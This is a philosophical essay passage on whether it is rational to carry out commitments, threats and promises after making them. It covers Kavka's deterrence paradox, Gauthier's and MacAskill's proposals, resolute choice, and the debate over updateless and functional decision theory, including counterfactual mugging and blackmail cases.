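Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, traces the dispute to the principle that if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, so are the choices that come from them. He calls this the Inheritance Principle. Someone who starts with a picture of the ideally rational person will find it obvious. Parfit instead starts with an aim and uses it to judge dispositions and acts separately, so he has no reason to expect the two judgements to agree. Darwall points out a tension in Gauthier's position. Gauthier also uses an aim to decide which dispositions are rational, so he has to explain why we may not use the same aim to judge the act.

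### The threat that has failed

Unlike the toxin drinker, who at least has a million dollars, someone whose threat has failed has gained nothing from it. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it sincerely intends to retaliate, because its enemy would probably discover a bluff through leaks or spies. But retaliation would kill millions of innocent people.

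Suppose an attack would kill 50 million people and retaliation would kill 50 million more. Suppose also that intending to retaliate reduces the chance of an attack from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. Without the intention, the expected number of deaths is 0.2 × 50 million = 10 million. With it, the number is 0.01 × 100 million = 1 million. Forming the intention therefore saves nine million lives on average. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating kills another 50 million people and saves nobody.

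Kavka argued that it can be right to form a deterrent intention to retaliate even if it would be wrong to act on it. This contradicts the common belief that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong, which Kavka thought holds for most intentions because their only important effects come through the intended act. A deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it succeeds, the occasion for retaliating never arises. The person who forms it need not want to retaliate.

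But Kavka thought that a rational and morally good leader could not form the intention to retaliate, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to do it. He calls any such agent "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". If she grits her teeth and promises herself to retaliate, she is only trying to form the intention. To form it, she would have to make herself less rational or less good.

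David Lewis shared Kavka's view of the nation's position. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains*, also mentions two ways to avoid the paradox, Anthony Kenny's conclusion that it is wrong even to form the intention and Gauthier's that it is right to carry it out. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, partly agreed with Gauthier, holding that a legitimate threat needs no separate justification when it is carried out. Brams and Kilgour thought Gauthier's calculation sensible only if earlier commitments guarantee that the threatener will retaliate. In that case, nobody has a decision left to make after the attack.

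Kavka notes that retaliation would still have some effect on the future, since it would punish the attackers' leaders and stop them from dominating the world after the war. A reader who feels some pull towards retaliating may be responding to these effects. If those leaders are already dead and nobody will ever face such a decision again, revenge is the only reason left to retaliate. In this case, the test removes nearly all the support for carrying out the threat, but it doesn't affect the argument that the intention was worth having.

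### Gauthier's revision

In 1984 Gauthier held that it is rational to carry out a threat if it was rational to make it. By 1994 he had changed his mind and proposed that a person who has made a commitment should compare how her life will go if she honours it with how it would have gone if she had never made it. If honouring it is at least as good, she should do so. Otherwise the commitment was foolish, and she should do whatever is best now.

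Suppose that being ill for a day is as bad for you as losing $10,000, that the neighbour's help is worth $1,000 to the farmer, and that returning the help costs him $400. We measure the owner's gains and losses relative to writing off the debt.

| Situation | Never committed | Honours the commitment | Breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin, with the million already paid | $0 | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
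| Harvest, after the neighbour has helped | $0 | $600 | $1,000 |
| Threat to sue, after the client has refused | $0 | −$1,000 | $0 |

Parfit decides by comparing the last two columns, so he would break all three commitments. Gauthier first compares "never committed" with "honours the commitment", so he would drink the toxin and help the neighbour but not sue.

The revision can rule out threats that are worth making. Suppose the owner's threat had an 80 per cent chance of making the client pay his $2,000, and that he would certainly have kept the money without it. Before he decided, threatening and then suing if necessary was worth 0.8 × $2,000 − 0.2 × $1,000 = $1,400 to her. But if she accepts Gauthier's new rule, she knows she won't sue, so she can't sincerely threaten to, and she loses that expected $1,400.

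Some promises fail in the same way. In one of Gauthier's examples, exchanging help with a neighbour has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 8 to you and is otherwise worth 0. Getting no help is worth 5. Promising to return help whatever happens therefore has an expected value of 6.4. But if the exchange turns out to be worth 0, keeping the promise leaves you worse off than if you had never made it, so under the new rule you would break it. Your neighbour gets 9 if she doesn't help you and 10 if she helps and you return it. If you return it only 80 per cent of the time, she gets 8 on average by helping, so she refuses and you get 5.

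### When earlier occasions replace later ones

Gauthier tried to defend carrying out some threats by treating them as part of a policy. A firm may threaten to retaliate whenever its competitors cut their prices. One act of retaliation may lose money, even counting its effect on the firm's reputation, but the firm can still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. In that case, Gauthier thought the firm should retaliate.

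This is very close to the owner's claim that being a firm that sues has already saved her money. Suppose that over her career the policy has brought in $40,000 from clients who would otherwise have defaulted, and has cost her $15,000 in suits. Suing her last client would lose her another $1,000, but she would still be $24,000 ahead, so on Gauthier's view she should sue. If he were the only client she had ever had, then on the same view she should not sue him. She has no future clients in either case. Gauthier's case for suing therefore depends on gains from earlier clients, whereas the ordinary argument from reputation depends on gains from later ones.

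Even if the earlier occasions are counted, it is hard to see why the owner should spend $1,000 because of money she will keep anyway. Parfit makes the same objection with higher stakes. Two men are stranded on an island, and one tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The second man makes himself the kind of person who ignores threats, and this saves his life. Later, when rescuers have just landed on the beach, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. A theory that adds up the past and future effects of a disposition implies that the second man should refuse and die, because the disposition has given him more life than it is about to take away.

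Parfit considers a narrower theory, on which it is rational to act on a disposition only if having it is useful at the time. On this theory, the man can rationally hand over the coconut. But people can also rationally break promises, because trustworthiness is useful while they are negotiating an agreement and often no longer useful when they have to keep it. The one exception Parfit allows is that someone who has to keep one agreement while negotiating the next may still benefit from being trustworthy, so it may be rational for her to keep the first.

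It is also hard to justify adopting a policy of making threats. According to Finkelstein, Mintoff objected that if the first threat fails, the policy has produced no benefits yet, and the agent can only hope for some later. An agent who foresees this can't justify adopting the policy. Finkelstein reports that Gauthier accepted the objection. She thinks the important difference is between plans with certain payoffs and plans with risky ones, rather than between promises and threats. This would explain why the risky promise to the neighbour fails as well.

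Gauthier had already ruled out what he called apocalyptic threats, where carrying out the threat would lose more than the whole policy could ever have gained. A rational nation therefore could not sincerely threaten nuclear retaliation that would destroy it too, and he withdrew his earlier defence of deterrence for such cases.

### Changing one's aims

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that neither of Gauthier's theories achieves its purpose. Before the neighbour helps, the farmer does best to be disposed to help her in return, but once she has helped, he does best to be disposed not to. His aims haven't changed, so if he judges dispositions by how well they serve those aims, he should switch. The neighbour can predict this, so she won't help him. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem, and it arises because Gauthier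 changes how the farmer reasons without changing what he wants.

MacIntosh also finds the 1994 theory inconsistent. Suppose the nation's leader could have herself brainwashed into wanting to retaliate. If she refused, her country would almost certainly be attacked, so the theory implies that she should accept. But the brainwashing would give her an intention that is irrational under the theory, so the theory also implies that she should refuse.

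His own solution is for her to change what she cares about. If a threat or promise is worth making, it is rational to first acquire a desire that carrying it out would satisfy. The farmer should come to care more about keeping his word than about saving a few days' work. When the time comes, he helps because that is what he most wants, and he has no reason to change back.

This avoids the reversion problem, but it changes the question. The farmer with the new desire is like the owner who sues because she would feel humiliated if she didn't. His act now serves one of his own aims, so even Parfit could call it rational, at least in the sense that it gets him what he wants. The proposal works without a second occasion, but only if the new desire lasts until the first occasion is over. If the desire fades as soon as the neighbour has finished, the farmer has no more reason to help than he had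 before.

### Resolve and reconsideration

Edward McClennen thought people could stick to a plan without changing their aims. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he compared ways of handling a plan one will later want to abandon. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts that she will abandon it and picks only from plans she expects to follow. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and then follows it because she adopted it.

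McClennen's argument is practical. If it is worth paying for a constraint, he would say, it is better still to get the same result without one. Suppose the farmer could pay somebody $10 to force him to return the neighbour's help, an arrangement Finkelstein considers. With the figures used above, he would end up with $590. A resolute farmer needs no enforcer and ends up with $600, while a sophisticated farmer with no enforcer harvests alone and gets nothing.

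The comparison shows that resolve is valuable, which Parfit could accept, but not that the farmer has a reason to be resolute once his crops are in. An enforcer he can't escape gives him such a reason, but a plan he can drop without penalty does not. McClennen's argument doesn't rely on repetition, but like Gauthier's it compares whole plans, and by then the farmer has only the last part of his plan left to choose.

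In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argues that people with limited time and attention need plans they don't constantly reconsider. Someone who has decided to take the train can buy a ticket and arrange to be met, which she couldn't do if she reconsidered every hour. It is therefore reasonable to have a habit of keeping to a plan unless something important changes, even though the habit will sometimes make her follow a plan she would have done better to drop.

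Those habits are beneficial over many plans, so Bratman's argument explicitly relies on repetition. It also gives a reason not to reconsider a plan, but no reason to go ahead after reconsidering. In the toxin case you have all afternoon to think, the drawback of drinking is obvious, and thinking about it takes little effort. Bratman disagreed with Gauthier about the puzzle and held that you should not drink.

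In later work he added that it matters whether you would be glad afterwards to have stuck to the plan. A woman who resists a drink because of her personal rule will probably be glad the next morning. You would not be glad to have drunk the toxin, because you would have had the million anyway. This explains why willpower can be rational even though drinking the toxin isn't, without requiring anyone to carry out a plan that no longer benefits them.

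### Paying for a coin that landed the wrong way

Updateless choice gives a different reason to go through with a commitment, one that requires no earlier decision. Its clearest test is *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid $100 had the coin landed tails. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100, and you choose whether to pay knowing how the coin landed.

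If you pay, you lose $100 and get nothing. Evidential and causal decision theorists both refuse, because they already know how the coin landed. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing was worth nothing. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best then, so she pays. Paying is the better policy even if Omega is imperfect, as long as its probability of predicting correctly is above 50.5 per cent.

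Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, makes this the general rule. The agent judges policies by the probabilities she had before she observed anything. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, develops a related idea, treating a decision as the output of a procedure that may also run elsewhere, for instance in a predictor's model of the agent. She should choose the output that has the best results wherever the procedure runs. This explains how her choice can be linked to an earlier prediction. But if she counted only the worlds in which the coin lands tails, she would still refuse to pay Omega, so she also has to choose her policy as if she had not yet seen the coin.

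Counterfactual mugging happens only once. We can add that Omega will never return, that nobody else will hear of it, and that paying will not affect your character. The updateless argument for paying is just as strong with these additions, because it never relied on repetition, reputation or character. But people who feel they ought to pay may be thinking of Omega as someone they made a bet with. People pay lost bets partly because others would otherwise stop betting with them, but you never agreed to this bet. If Omega came back every day and judged you by your past behaviour, anyone patient enough would pay. With one toss and no agreement, we doubt that many people would feel they should pay unless they already accepted the updateless theory.

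The disagreement is about why an agent should care how a policy looked before she learned what she knows now. Updateless theorists answer that agents who care about this get more on average across the ways the coin could have landed. Critics reply that this average includes $10,000 that the agent knows she will never get. It can also be unclear how much of her knowledge she should set aside. If Omega had used the ten-thousandth digit of pi instead of a coin, an agent who happened to know that digit would have to decide whether to reason as if she didn't.

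Updateless reasoning also supports carrying out a deterrent threat that has failed. With the figures used earlier, a policy of retaliation saves nine million lives on average, so an updateless leader who wants as few deaths as possible would retaliate after an attack. Gauthier reached the same conclusion in 1984, and it is just as hard to accept here. The result also depends on how the other side chooses its policy. Gauthier suggested that threats might be pointless among fully rational people, because the rational response to a would-be threatener may be a policy of resisting threats. On Parfit's island, one man always carries out his threats and another always ignores threats. Each policy works well against most people, but together the two men blow themselves up.

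### The blackmail letter and the bomb

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has started a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. Publication would also hurt the blackmailer, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because people who would refuse don't get blackmailed this way.

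Wolfgang Schwarz objected to this kind of reasoning in a 2018 post called *On Functional Decision Theory*. He argued that once someone is being blackmailed, she can no longer avoid the blackmail and can only choose between losing a little and losing a lot. Agents who refuse may be better off, but this is because they face better situations, not because they choose well in this one.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend refusing on the grounds that the victim's policy helps determine whether the letter arrives at all. This is a good reason to have the policy in advance, but it depends heavily on the blackmailer's accuracy. Suppose she sends letters to 99 per cent of people who would pay and, by mistake, to 1 per cent of those who wouldn't. People who would pay then lose $990 on average, and people who would refuse lose $10,000. Refusing is the better policy only if she mistakenly sends letters to fewer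 than about 1 in 1,000 of those who would refuse. Our sympathy for refusing probably comes from ordinary cases, in which a blackmailer who has been paid once comes back for more. If neither she nor anyone else will blackmail the victim again, the only remaining reason to refuse is the link between the victim's policy and the blackmailer's prediction.

In another of Schwarz's examples, a man must decide whether to have children, knowing that they would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all, so the theory tells him to have children. A defender can say that families who reason this way are more likely to have members who exist, but the man already knows he exists, and nothing he does now could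 change that. No observer could reward his disposition, and there is no later occasion on which it could benefit him. We have no intuition that favours the theory's advice here.

William MacAskill went further in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), with a case in which you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She erred only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying she had predicted that you would take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, and no one will ever predict your actions again.

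MacAskill's example already excludes observers and later occasions, yet functional decision theory still recommends the left box. Judged in advance, a policy of taking it saves $100 almost every time at a tiny risk of death, which makes it the better policy unless you value your life at more than a trillion trillion times $100. But when you choose, you can see the bomb in the left box, and MacAskill thinks that if you know for certain what each option will bring, you should take the one that is better for you.

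*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a reply posted on the same forum in 2021, correctly points out that people who would take the left box almost never face the bomb, so they do better overall. But this compares policies, and MacAskill asked what to do in the one case where the policy has failed. Supposing that you might be a simulation inside the predictor's mind can't help much. If the chance of that were 50%, taking the left box would be as likely to burn you to death as to save someone $100.

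MacAskill also objects that most real predictions don't depend on running anybody's decision procedure. For example, a predictor might rely on people's nationality if it correlated with their choices. The functional theorist would then see no link between her decision and the prediction. It also isn't always clear which procedure a physical object is running. Two calculators whose answers differ only by a minus sign might be doing different sums, or the same sum with different display conventions. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no complete account of what would follow if a procedure had produced a different output.

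### Making the commitment in time

A causal decision theorist can accept almost everything in these stories about which dispositions are useful. She advises people to commit themselves beforehand if they expect to need a commitment, but not to act as if they had made one when they haven't. Before Omega predicts anything, she would sign a contract that forced her to pay $100 if the coin landed tails. If the contract costs $50 and Omega takes account of it, signing is worthwhile as long as she thinks there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that Omega will turn up, even if they would meet only once. If she first hears of Omega after the coin has landed, she keeps her $100.

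The legal theorist Larry Alexander and the philosopher Warren Quinn have challenged the distinction between being bound and acting as if one were. As Finkelstein describes their argument about punishment, if it is legitimate to threaten someone with harm to deter a wrong, it is also legitimate to build a machine that will inflict the harm automatically, and if a machine may inflict it, so may a person. Alexander accepts that this would allow a town to protect a courthouse lawn with an automatic machine gun, provided it gave enough warning. Finkelstein replies that with a machine, the threat and its execution are one choice, made when there was still somebody to deter. A person who decides after the offence makes a second choice, and must justify that one.

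Committing in advance, as the causal theorist advises, isn't always possible. Kavka's leader can't become someone who would retaliate just by deciding to, and a traveller who never expects to break down won't prepare for it. Advance commitments therefore protect people only in situations they foresaw, and only if they found a commitment that would hold. An updateless agent needs neither foresight nor a binding commitment, because she does what she would have committed herself to do.

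The causal theorist accepts that the gap is a real loss but denies that a later act can repair it. If the owner expects trouble from her last client, she can sign the contract with the lawyer and tell the client about it before he decides whether to pay. If she didn't sign and he has refused to pay, suing him will cost her another $1,000 without giving her the benefit she would have had from signing.
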